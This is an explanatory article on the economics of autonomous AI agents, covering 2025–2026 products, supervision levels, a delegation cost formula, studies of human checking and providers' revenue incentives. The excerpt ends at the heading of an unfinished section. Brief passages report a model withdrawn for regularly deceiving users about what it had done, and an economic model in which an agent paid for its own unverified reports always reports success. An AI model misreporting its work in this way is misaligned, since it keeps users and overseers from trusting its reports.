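# Economic incentives behind the race to build autonomous AI agents

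## What these agents are and who is selling them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, using software, online accounts and sometimes money. Engineers have used the word "agent" since the 1990s for much simpler programs, and no definition is generally accepted. The agents that companies now compete to sell run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the second half of 2026, Meta released an agent called Muse, OpenAI released Dots, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok Bot, and investors put a billion dollars into Instinct, a startup that sells its own agent.

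The user of an agent is the person or firm it acts for. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent and sells access to it. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. Supervision means that a person checks or approves what the agent does, before or after it takes effect.

For a conference trip to Lisbon, a chatbot can suggest airlines, likely fares and a neighbourhood to stay in, but the user still has to search, type in the passport number and pay. An agent with access to the user's calendar, email and card can book the trip and return a confirmation. If it buys the wrong fare, the charge is already on the user's card, whereas a wrong fare in a chatbot's answer takes only a minute to check. Eric Freeman, who hosts a weekly AI programme for the publisher O'Reilly, described the change as one from "help me do this" to "here's the job, come back when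 you need me". Travel makes up about half, by value, of what users buy through the personal-agent company Instinct, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with the company's founder on a Chinese business news site.

### How an agent books a trip

Suppose the user asks for flights and a hotel near the conference hall, 13 to 17 October, for under $1,500. The agent then works in a loop:

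1. It reads the screen. Software around the model takes a picture of the browser window and passes it to the model, along with the goal and a record of the steps so far.
2. It chooses one action, such as clicking the departure field, typing a date, going back a page or putting a question to the user.
3. It acts. The software turns the model's choice into a real click or keystroke.
4. It checks the result against a fresh picture. If the airline's calendar has jumped to November, the model has to spot this and pick an action that undoes it.
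5. It goes round again, until the confirmation page appears or it reaches something it may not do alone.

OpenAI describes much the same cycle in the help pages for the agent it released in 2025, which used screenshots to navigate pages and adjust after errors. This checking matters because a booking like this can easily take fifty actions. An agent that got each one right 99% of the time and never caught a mistake would complete all fifty without error only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605). But every check means running the model again. On the economics of agents, Freeman notes that a single task can turn into dozens of model calls once an agent searches, uses tools, reviews its own work and starts other agents to help.

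A model needs training beyond reading text to learn this skill. OpenAI built Operator, its first browser agent, by taking a model that could interpret images and training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that the company trained the model on the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen. This approach is attractive because the agent can, in principle, use any website that a person can, so the airline does not have to build anything for it.

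Agents can also use some programs without going through the screen. Many programs offer an API, which lets other programs send them requests directly, and in late 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to such tools. An agent planning the Lisbon trip might read the calendar through a direct connection but click through a small hotel's website. A direct connection tends to be quicker where one exists. In *Vibe Check*, a hands-on review of OpenAI's new products for the newsletter Every, Shipper (2026) found that a Dot's edits to a Google document "practically crawl in" when the agent works through its browser, a lag that OpenAI's own document editor does not have.

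Operator already worked in a browser in the cloud, and the 2026 products extend the idea to a whole computer. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer that exists as software in Meta's data centres, with its own browser and a store for the user's passwords. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), no one else's agent can reach that machine, Muse can use a password without seeing it, and a separate agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. These are Meta's own claims about its design. Dots each have a cloud computer too, which the user can open at any time to watch the work, and with permission they can also operate the user's laptop. Instinct has gone furthest in making its agent resemble a human assistant. The agent has no app of its own, and users text it, phone it or forward it emails.

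The practical benefit is that the search for a Lisbon hotel continues after the user shuts the laptop. The drawback, at least in the first version of Dots, was confusion about where the agent should work. Shipper reports that both he and his Dot were unsure whether it should use its own computer, the browser inside ChatGPT or a separate conversation it had started.

### How much an agent does before it asks

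The same loop can run with very different amounts of supervision, and it helps to separate three grades of independence.

The least autonomous agents ask before each action. For example, an agent proposes a flight and waits for approval before filling in the passenger's name. This saves the user some typing, but the task still takes almost as much attention. OpenAI's 2025 agent worked much like this for email, which required "active supervision", and it refused high-risk actions such as bank transfers, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. When a site required a login, the agent paused and the user took over the browser.

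At the middle grade, the agent asks only before actions with serious consequences. It might compare forty hotels and fill in every form on its own, then stop for approval before paying. Most agents that companies now sell to the public work this way by default. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) says that Grok Bots "only come back when something needs your approval". Approval matters for more than purchases, since an email to the wrong person can do more harm than a bad hotel. Users can partly decide what the agent does without asking. Muse's users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it, and Fried's *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (2026) reports that Dots' users set boundaries on what the agent can do on its own.

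At the highest grade, the agent acts alone in the background. After booking the Lisbon trip, it keeps watching the flight, and if the airline moves it, the agent rebooks and tells the user afterwards. Instinct, as publicly described, comes closest to this. 虎嗅网 describes it as an agent that uses websites by itself, reads verification codes from banks and shops, charges the user's card and works toward a goal for months. The company says it screens both incoming material and the agent's own actions for trouble.

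Marketing for these products tends to conflate working unsupervised with acting without approval. Dots show that an agent can do the first without the second. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a Dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, but its connections to the user's apps are then read-only, so it cannot send or change anything. A Dot therefore has the least authority when it is being most proactive. Shipper reports that while he was rescheduling a flight, his Dot warned him, without being asked, that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not yet read, but it did not move the meeting. Riley describes a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His Dot prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

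Even so, agents are being given broader tasks. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the 2025 product, advises against vague instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything." By September 2026, Shipper's Dot was sorting his incoming email and Slack messages as an ongoing task. OpenAI has added safeguards, including an automatic review of any action that could involve a user's accounts or share information, and a monitor that can pause or stop an agent, but it still tells users to review consequential work.

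### The race, from 2024 to December 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic became the first to offer a general computer-using model, a test version of Claude that could move a cursor, click and type. Google showed a browser agent called Project Mariner that December. OpenAI released Operator, which filled in forms and placed orders on the web, on 23 January 2025. ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes it as an extension of Operator that could also connect to accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* says OpenAI pioneered AI that takes over browsers, whereas The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant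 capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025) presented ChatGPT agent as following similar launches by Google and Anthropic. OpenAI has a good claim to the early consumer product, but its claim to the technique is weaker because Anthropic's model came out first.

These agents did one job at a time and stopped when it was done. Their first big market was programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex in May, and both take an instruction, write and run code, read the error messages and try again. Code suits this loop unusually well because a program either runs or it doesn't, which makes the result easy to check. By the autumn of 2026, these two products were the industry's standard for fast growth, and 虎嗅网 illustrated how quickly Instinct was gaining users by saying that it had outpaced them. SpaceXAI entered this market late, releasing its first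 coding agent in May 2026.

Most of the 2026 products resemble OpenClaw, an agent that came from outside the large companies and spread among programmers early that year. OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone can read and alter its code. Its users run it themselves and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps. By September it was popular with developers but had yet to catch on widely, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). The companies then seem to have largely repackaged its design. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* says that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, and ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026) repeats a description of Instinct as "OpenClaw for normal people".

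SpaceXAI released Grok Bot on 11 August 2026. It made the product with Cursor, a company known for its coding software, while the two companies were merging, as Hall noted in *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app* (2026). Grok Bot began as an internal tool, and SpaceXAI says its teams used Bots for sales, office operations and bug fixes before the public release. A user can run several Bots at once, with a lead Bot assigning work to specialists in areas such as expenses or recruiting. *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, 龙's article for a Chinese financial news site, called the launch Musk's latest attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

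Later in August, people in Silicon Valley were talking about Instinct, an agent available only by invitation. Its founder, Noah Shinn, had been a researcher at Sierra, another AI company, and his small team had built the agent largely by combining and adjusting other developers' models. On 28 September the company announced that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, four times its valuation a month earlier. *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) also reported the deal.

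On 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, an update to the model behind its agent, Muse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made major model announcements that week, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described the release as an effort to keep pace with them. Muse itself launched in the United States on 8 September. It differed from its rivals mainly in being aimed at the general public. People could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, it was free for most purposes, and it topped the download charts in its first days. Oman Observer called it one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company.

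OpenAI responded on 29 September with Dots, available first to subscribers on its more expensive plans. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, recounts that a day earlier the company had announced it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The summary adds that executives spent part of the launch assuring people that Dots ran on the better-behaved GPT-6 Astra. Shipper liked the idea and used his Dot constantly, but he often ran into permission problems and dropped messages, and he told most readers to wait a week or two.

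Competition probably had more influence on when each company released its agent, and to whom, than on whether it built one. Press coverage presents every launch as a reply to the last one, and there is some direct evidence of this for OpenAI. The Information reported before Dots launched that the company was preparing features to counter Grok Bot and considering a response to Muse. Otherwise, the evidence is weaker. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a product long in development, Grok Bot grew out of an internal prototype, and OpenAI's staff were already using Dots on their own work before its release. The three weeks between Muse and Dots were also too short to build such a system.

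It has pushed the companies towards each other's customers. On the day OpenAI launched Dots for professionals, Meta connected Muse to a range of tools that small businesses use, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a product for billions of people someday. ByteDance, Tencent and Manus have also released personal agents. Fried judged that Apple, whose revamped Siri comes with every iPhone, had not yet reached the agent stage. In the latest move, Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI opened Dots on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, down from a minimum of $100 for individuals, and launched them in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. By then the suggested uses had become domestic. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, for example, a Dot notices that the price of a television the user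 bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### What the sellers hope to be paid for

Companies expect to gain from agents in four ways, and the Lisbon trip could involve all of them. An employer may need fewer hours from the person who used to arrange travel. OpenAI is pursuing this saving in labour with its specialist Dots, which it is piloting with businesses after testing them on its own procurement and invoices. The user may pay a subscription, as Dots require and as Muse offers to heavy users. A travel firm that builds its own agent on someone else's model pays a usage fee, which providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. And the hotel may pay the provider a merchant commission, a share of the sale in return for the order. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,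 has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Shinn has the same plan for Instinct and rejects advertising, arguing that an agent funded by adverts would end up manipulating its users. A commission may raise the same worry, since the hotel pays it and the user may never see it.

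## Economic theory of when delegating a task to an agent pays

A user gains from an agent only if the labour it saves is worth more than the agent's price, the time spent checking its work and the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. A short formula puts these together. Compared with doing the task by hand, the average gain per task is

gain = pV − c − m − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Here p is the agent's chance of success, V is the value of the labour that a success saves, c is the cost of the agent, and m is the cost of checking its work. Checking catches a share d of the failures, and L is the loss from a failure that checking misses, minus the value of any work the agent spared the user. When a check catches a failure, the user does the task by hand, saves no labour, and still pays c and m.

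### A worked example

The conference trip to Lisbon can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Booking it by hand takes two hours, and the user values an hour at $40, so V is $80. The agent charges $5 and gets the booking right 80% of the time. Checking the booking takes 15 minutes, or $10 of the user's time, and catches 90% of failures.

Over a hundred such trips, the agent saves $6,400 of labour and costs $500, and twenty bookings go wrong. A user who never checks suffers all twenty losses. Checking every booking costs $1,000 and catches eighteen of the failures, so it is worth doing only if L, the loss from each failed booking, exceeds about $56. With checking, the agent saves $4,900 before the losses from the two remaining failures. If L exceeds $2,450, those losses are greater than the saving, and the user should do the booking by hand.

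So if a mistake means a $40 change fee, the user should let the agent work unchecked. If it means a $500 nonrefundable ticket, the user should check the agent's work. If the agent would be reserving rooms for a whole company and a mistake would cost $5,000, the user shouldn't delegate the task to it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the same three choices from a more general model. The worker decides how much effort to put into checking, with each increase in effort catching fewer additional errors, and can also make mistakes when doing the task by hand. In this model, workers should switch abruptly between the choices. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating every similar task, so a tiny improvement in the agent can move a worker from delegating none of them to delegating all of them. The switch becomes more gradual when the model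 includes a cost that rises with the amount delegated.

### Why better agents get less supervision

Checking is worth its cost when (1 − p)dL is greater than m. Suppose the agent improves and now succeeds 98% of the time. Checking a hundred bookings still costs $1,000, but only two of them go wrong, so checking now pays only if L exceeds about $556. A user with $300 at stake on each booking would gain by checking the weaker agent but not the better one.

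A more reliable agent may therefore not reduce the number of bad bookings, because the user stops checking its work. With the weaker agent and a careful user, two bad bookings in a hundred get through. The better agent fails a tenth as often, but with no checking, two in a hundred still get through. If the agent had improved only to a 97% success rate, the user would still have been right to stop checking, and three in a hundred would have gotten through. The user is still better off with the 98% agent, because the average gain rises from $43 to about $67.

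People do seem to put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. In both experiments a person made the decision with the AI's advice, and an agent that acts by itself gives its user even less reason to look closely.

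Oversight is harder when a firm pays someone else to do the checking. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a more reliable AI makes it more expensive to keep its human checker vigilant. The Lisbon example shows roughly why. Suppose the employer can't see whether the checker looked, and so pays a bonus whenever the booking turns out right. With the weaker agent, $10 worth of effort raises the chance of a bonus by 18 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $56. With the better agent, the same effort adds only 1.8 points, so the bonus has to be at least $556. The employer would owe that on nearly every booking, for a task that saves $80. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may drop the checker and accept occasional failures,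 delay adopting the AI, or even prefer a less reliable one.

### How much checking catches

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the example's assumption that a check catches 90% of failures. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks on others, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the rest. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

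Using 39% in the formula narrows the range in which checking is the best choice, mostly by lowering its upper limit. A user may therefore be wrong to think that a check makes a $1,000 mistake tolerable.

| Agent's success rate | Failures caught by checking | Leave unsupervised if L is | Check if L is | Do by hand if L is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | below $56 | $56 to $2,450 | above $2,450 |
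| 98% | 90% | below $556 | $556 to $31,700 | above $31,700 |
| 80% | 39% | below about $130 | about $130 to $400 | above about $400 |

The 39% is probably too low for agents' failures in general, because it covers only defects designed to be hard to see, and participants readily noticed the visible failures. They also had little at stake. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions had done. But the experiment also suggests that d and m are linked. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so a user who wants a high d may have to spend more time.

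Past successes also make people less vigilant. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught one in eleven, although that figure comes from only six people.

With the Lisbon numbers and the weaker agent, a check that catches less than about 17% of failures is not worth doing at any value of L. The user should either trust the agent or do the job themselves. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, reaches a similar result with simulations. Adding a person to a machine gave the best results on complex tasks if the two complemented each other, but otherwise could do worse than either alone.

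Huang and colleagues illustrate this with records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician alone matched the experts on every label in 45% of cases, compared with 37% for the AI alone and 39% for the clinician using the AI's output. Using the AI took the clinician about a third less time than working alone. They infer that the clinician's checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors and took up most of the time spent. That estimate is fragile because the gap between 37% and 39% is a single case, and they offer it as an illustration of how to fit the model to data.

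### Which tasks suit an agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists the features of a task that should decide how to delegate it. The two that matter most here are verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to confirm the result, which affects m and d. A test suite can check a program in seconds, while checking open-ended research may take an expert days. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which mainly affects L. A user can easily correct an email draft, but not an email that has already been sent. The formula also assumes that a check catches the failure before the damage, so when an action is hard to reverse, such as trading shares or deleting a database, the user has to check before the agent acts.

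This helps to explain why most agents on sale ask for approval before they pay or send an email but not before they compare hotels. Checking the price and date just before payment takes the user little effort, and it happens just as L is about to rise sharply. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues more generally that the capacity for checking is limited and should go where it improves results most. A code reviewer who keeps rereading a reliable module has less time for a fragile one. For a user with an hour to check many delegated tasks, that means ranking them by (1 − p)dL per minute of checking. An agent's most reliable work can rank near the top if L is large enough.

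Tomašev and colleagues describe a complexity floor, below which a task is so small that the overhead of agreeing terms and verifying the result may exceed its value. In the Lisbon example, if the agent is the weaker one and a mistake costs nothing, delegation pays only when the labour saved is worth at least $6.25 without checking, or $18.75 with it. Writing clear instructions also takes time, which would raise both figures. Tomašev and colleagues also note that monitoring an agent closely on a high-stakes task may cost so much that hiring a person is cheaper.

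Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and hardly falls. More work would then be cheap to delegate but too expensive to check. How far this happens depends on how much of the checking can be automated. Tomašev and colleagues propose breaking work up until each piece is small enough for an automatic test or a formal proof, which would also lower m. That looks feasible for much of programming but harder for choosing a hotel that someone will like.

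### Search and bargaining costs

The formula takes the task as given, but agents may also change which tasks people attempt. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating and enforcing agreements, and that firms exist partly to avoid them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that agents could do much of this work very cheaply. They expect people to use agents either to make better decisions or to make equally good, perhaps slightly worse, decisions with far less effort. V measures the second motive, saving effort. For example, a user may happily accept a slightly more expensive hotel to save an evening of searching.

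Bargaining shows the difference most clearly, because a person negotiating a rent wants to finish quickly, while an agent's time costs almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Agents could also take on tasks that nobody would otherwise do. If asking thirty Lisbon hotels for a discount would save $30 but take two hours by hand, no one whose time is worth $40 an hour would do it, because the labour would cost $80. An agent that charges $5 and succeeds 80% of the time would produce an average gain of $19, before any losses from mistakes. In such cases V is the value of the result, since there was no labour to save.

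These gains can shrink once everyone has an agent. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of the job market, where applying has become so easy that many firms already receive several times as many applications as before and find it harder to pick the right person. They also note that price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, partly because sellers found ways to make comparison difficult. Many economists had expected those differences to disappear.

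An agent also needs information about what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to contracts, which can never cover every situation. For example, a user might ask for a hotel near the conference hall without thinking to mention a dislike of ground-floor rooms. The more such unstated preferences matter, the less it helps that an agent can search with little effort. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf but represent those people slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. This theoretical result is about matching people, so it probably applies more to choosing a business partner than a flight.

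Economists disagree about whether agents will make firms larger or smaller. Hadfield and Koh think agents could make firms much larger by easing the coordination and motivation problems that have limited firms' growth. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if agents make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, firms will outsource more and may shrink, though the cost of switching core record-keeping systems would hold large parts of them together. Both start from Coase but differ on whether agents lower the cost of coordination more inside firms or between them, which theory alone can't settle.

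### What the formula leaves out

L includes only the user's own losses. Suppose a mistake costs $300, of which $250 falls on somebody else, such as a hotel left with an empty room. The user loses only $50, less than the $56 at which checking becomes worthwhile, so it makes sense for the user not to check, even though the check would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the main market failure with agents, since firms keep the gains from unverified work and pass on part of the risk. It can also happen inside a company. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker who decides whether to check loses less from a failure than the employer does. The usual remedy is liability, and *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide it between an AI's maker, who chooses its accuracy and price,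 and its user. Hadfield and Koh note that agents make this harder because the law is usually reluctant to hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If 10,000 users each face a 2% chance of a bad booking, that could mean 200 scattered failures every day. But copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake, so it could also mean 49 days without failures followed by 10,000 at once. The average is the same, but airlines, banks and insurers would find only the scattered failures easy to absorb. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Shared mistakes also make it less effective to cut supervision costs by having one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may miss the same errors,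 so d would be lowest for the failures that the first agent is prone to.

Checking is also a skill, and people may lose it without practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They add that users who must approve many requests in a row stop reading them. If d fell from 90% to 50%, the largest loss at which checked delegation still made sense would drop from $2,450 to $490. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in a model that when skills depend on use, more AI assistance can lower productivity. There is still little direct evidence about agents, and much of Mitchell and colleagues' case rests on older kinds of automation and on users' own reports. But Dissanayake and colleagues'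 results are consistent with it. Participants with stronger Python skills caught more hidden defects, while those with more experience using agents did not.

Finally, the user has to guess p and L. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that people judge an AI by the features of a task that matter for humans. Someone who has watched an agent write a difficult program may assume that it is sure to book a flight correctly, but the first doesn't imply the second. Rare disasters make L hard to judge too, because a user can delegate for months without seeing one. Such errors can be expensive. Suppose the user has $300 at stake and believes that the agent succeeds 98% of the time, when it actually succeeds 80% of the time. The user doesn't check and expects to gain about $67 per booking, but loses $1 on average. Checking would have brought a gain of $43.

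## Economic theory of why providers race and what that does to control

The user's formula treats the agent's price and reliability as fixed, but the provider chooses both. The provider also chooses how often the agent stops to ask the user, how much computing power it uses on a task and which shops it looks at first. These choices depend on how the provider makes money and how much it would lose if a rival got ahead.

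### How each source of revenue shapes an agent

A flat-rate plan brings in the same amount however much the agent does. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and each task costs the provider $0.50 in computing. At ten tasks a month the provider keeps $15, and at sixty it loses $10. The provider therefore prefers light users, and can save money by running a cheaper model or having the agent check its work less often. The risk that dissatisfied users will cancel limits such cuts, but a missing check is hard to notice until something goes wrong. BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* (2025) predicts that some software sellers with shrinking margins will cap usage or keep agents for their premium tiers.

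Under per-token billing, by contrast, a booking that takes the agent a hundred steps earns the provider roughly twice as much as one that takes fifty, although the user wants only the booking. The provider earns money on every extra check, which is good for control, but it earns just as much from unnecessary steps.

Some providers charge by result. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each query that its agent resolves without passing it to a person, according to the investment firm Scale Venture Partners. The provider pays for failed attempts, so it has a reason to make the agent reliable and cheap to run. Dalmia (2026), in *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that this exposes the provider to very high running costs. Charging by result also gives the provider a reason to define success generously, since a customer who gives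 up in frustration may look the same in the records as one who got an answer. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), an agent that earns a bonus based on its own unverified report always reports success.

A merchant commission pays the provider only if the user buys something. Suppose two similar Lisbon hotels cost $380 and $400, and the cheaper one pays a 5% commission while the other pays 10%. The provider earns $19 from the first and $40 from the second, so if the agent picks the more expensive hotel, the provider earns $21 more and the user pays $20 more. If both hotels paid 10%, the provider would earn only $2 more from the expensive one. A uniform commission therefore removes most of the reason to favour one seller over another, but the provider still earns nothing if the agent suggests staying with a friend.

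With paid placement, the hotel pays to appear earlier or more often among the agent's choices, whether or not the user books. Search engines already sell this, but their users can scroll past the adverts, whereas a user whose agent reports a single hotel sees no alternatives. Steering isn't always bad for users, though. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI deliberately biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price.

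Finally, providers can use data from each abandoned booking to learn where their agents fail. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once, which could push the market towards a few large firms. Providers therefore have a reason to release early, offer a free plan and let the agent attempt more of each task.

### Paying for work that nobody can see

Moral hazard arises when someone pays for work they can't observe and the party doing it can profit from that. Billing by the token is a clear case, because even the size of the bill can be hard to check. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, but the word can also be split into four. The user sees only the word, so a dishonest provider could charge for four. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that finds longer but still plausible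 splits, and it cost less to run than it brought in. They prove that charging by the character would remove this incentive. That change wouldn't stop a provider from letting its agent write more than the task needs. The paper shows that overcharging is possible and profitable, but it gives no evidence that any provider does it.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a broader problem. The provider chooses which model to run and how many tokens to spend, and the user sees only the quality of the result. A provider that bills by the token can profit by having the agent think too long about an easy problem, or by secretly running a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson therefore consider a different contract, in which the provider receives a share α of the result's value and pays for the computing itself. For a given model, they assume that

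quality = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where x is the number of tokens, M is the best the model can do and k is how quickly it gets there. Early tokens help a lot and later ones very little. If each token costs c, the provider earns α times the quality, minus cx, so it stops when the next token would cost more than its share of the improvement.

Their main result is that as α rises, the provider at first spends more tokens on the cheap model, then switches at a threshold to the better model, and quality jumps. They tested this on mathematics problems with two sizes of the open model Llama 3.2, pricing the larger one at four times as much per token. The threshold was 37%. Their fitted curves imply that the provider would solve about 47% of the problems if offered slightly less than that, and about 70% if offered slightly more. If solving every problem is worth 100 to the user, offering 37% leaves the user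 with about 45. Offering 14%, the best share if only the small model existed, leaves about 37. A user who offers too little may therefore get the cheap model without knowing it and be worse off.

This contract depends on the user being able to judge quality, and the main model includes no cost for doing so. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who checked an agent's code missed most of the hidden defects. Paying by result gives the provider no reason to avoid a defect that the user will never find. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, expect AI to make it harder at first for clients to see what they are paying a consultant for. Results may become easier to measure once agents are part of the client's own operations. If so, payment by result should spread later, starting with tasks that have a clear test of success.

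### Why wages look like a bigger prize than software

A conventional software company competes for its customers' software budgets, while a company selling agents can also compete for part of what they spend on staff. A hypothetical firm with 100 employees might spend $60,000 a year on each employee's wages and $1,200 on their software, or $6 million and $120,000 in total. An agent that did 5% of the work would save $300,000 in wages, more than twice the software budget. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a matching change in how firms buy, with more attention to the output an agent will generate and less to how much their staff will use it. Agents also threaten conventional software companies, many of which charge for each employee who uses their programs. Dalmia points out that this income collapses when one agent replaces many users.

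The labour an agent saves only limits the most a provider can charge. In the Lisbon example, a careful user with $300 at stake gains about $43 per booking from the weaker agent after paying $5 for it, so a provider without rivals could charge up to about $48. Rivals with similar agents would push the price down towards the running cost, and users would keep most of the saving. Shahidi and colleagues attribute the high fees of some human agents partly to the scarcity of the best ones, but a provider can run as many copies of its best agent as its computers allow.

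Providers can therefore charge high prices only while they stay ahead, and a small lead could be worth a lot. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If a landlord has the best agent, a tenant may have to pay for it too, to avoid getting a worse deal than before.

### Lock-in, and open or closed markets

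An agent is harder to leave once it holds the user's accounts, preferences and history. Su notes that products such as Muse and OpenClaw keep an account and a long-term memory, and that users lose this continuity when they replace the agent. If teaching a new agent the same things would take ten hours, a user who values an hour at $40 will switch only for an improvement worth more than $400. The current provider could therefore charge $30 a month more than an equally good rival for a year, or $360 in total, and still keep the user.

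Providers expect that income, so they compete hardest for people who have not yet chosen an agent. A provider can profit from giving its agent away at first, and from asking for access to more accounts than the task needs, because each connected account makes it harder for the user to leave. If new users judge agents by how little effort they take, the provider can also profit from removing approval steps.

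The strength of lock-in depends partly on whether agents can deal with one another freely. In an open market, any user's agent could contact any seller's agent, much as any browser can open any website. Users could change agents without losing access to sellers, so a provider that steered them badly would lose them. In a closed market, or walled garden, a provider lets its agent deal only with businesses it has admitted, as phone companies do with their app stores. The provider can keep out fraudulent sellers, settle disputes and perhaps insure users against the agent's mistakes. But it can also charge sellers a high commission, since they have no other way to reach its users.

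An open market doesn't guarantee neutral advice. Agents would still need a way to find and rank millions of sellers, and if one ranking service dominated, it could sell placement too. Companies would also have to agree on standards for identity and security, whereas the owner of a closed market can impose its own and shut out an agent that misbehaves. Shahidi and colleagues expect decisions about excluding rival agents to affect how concentrated the industry becomes and who gets the gains.

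### A model of the race

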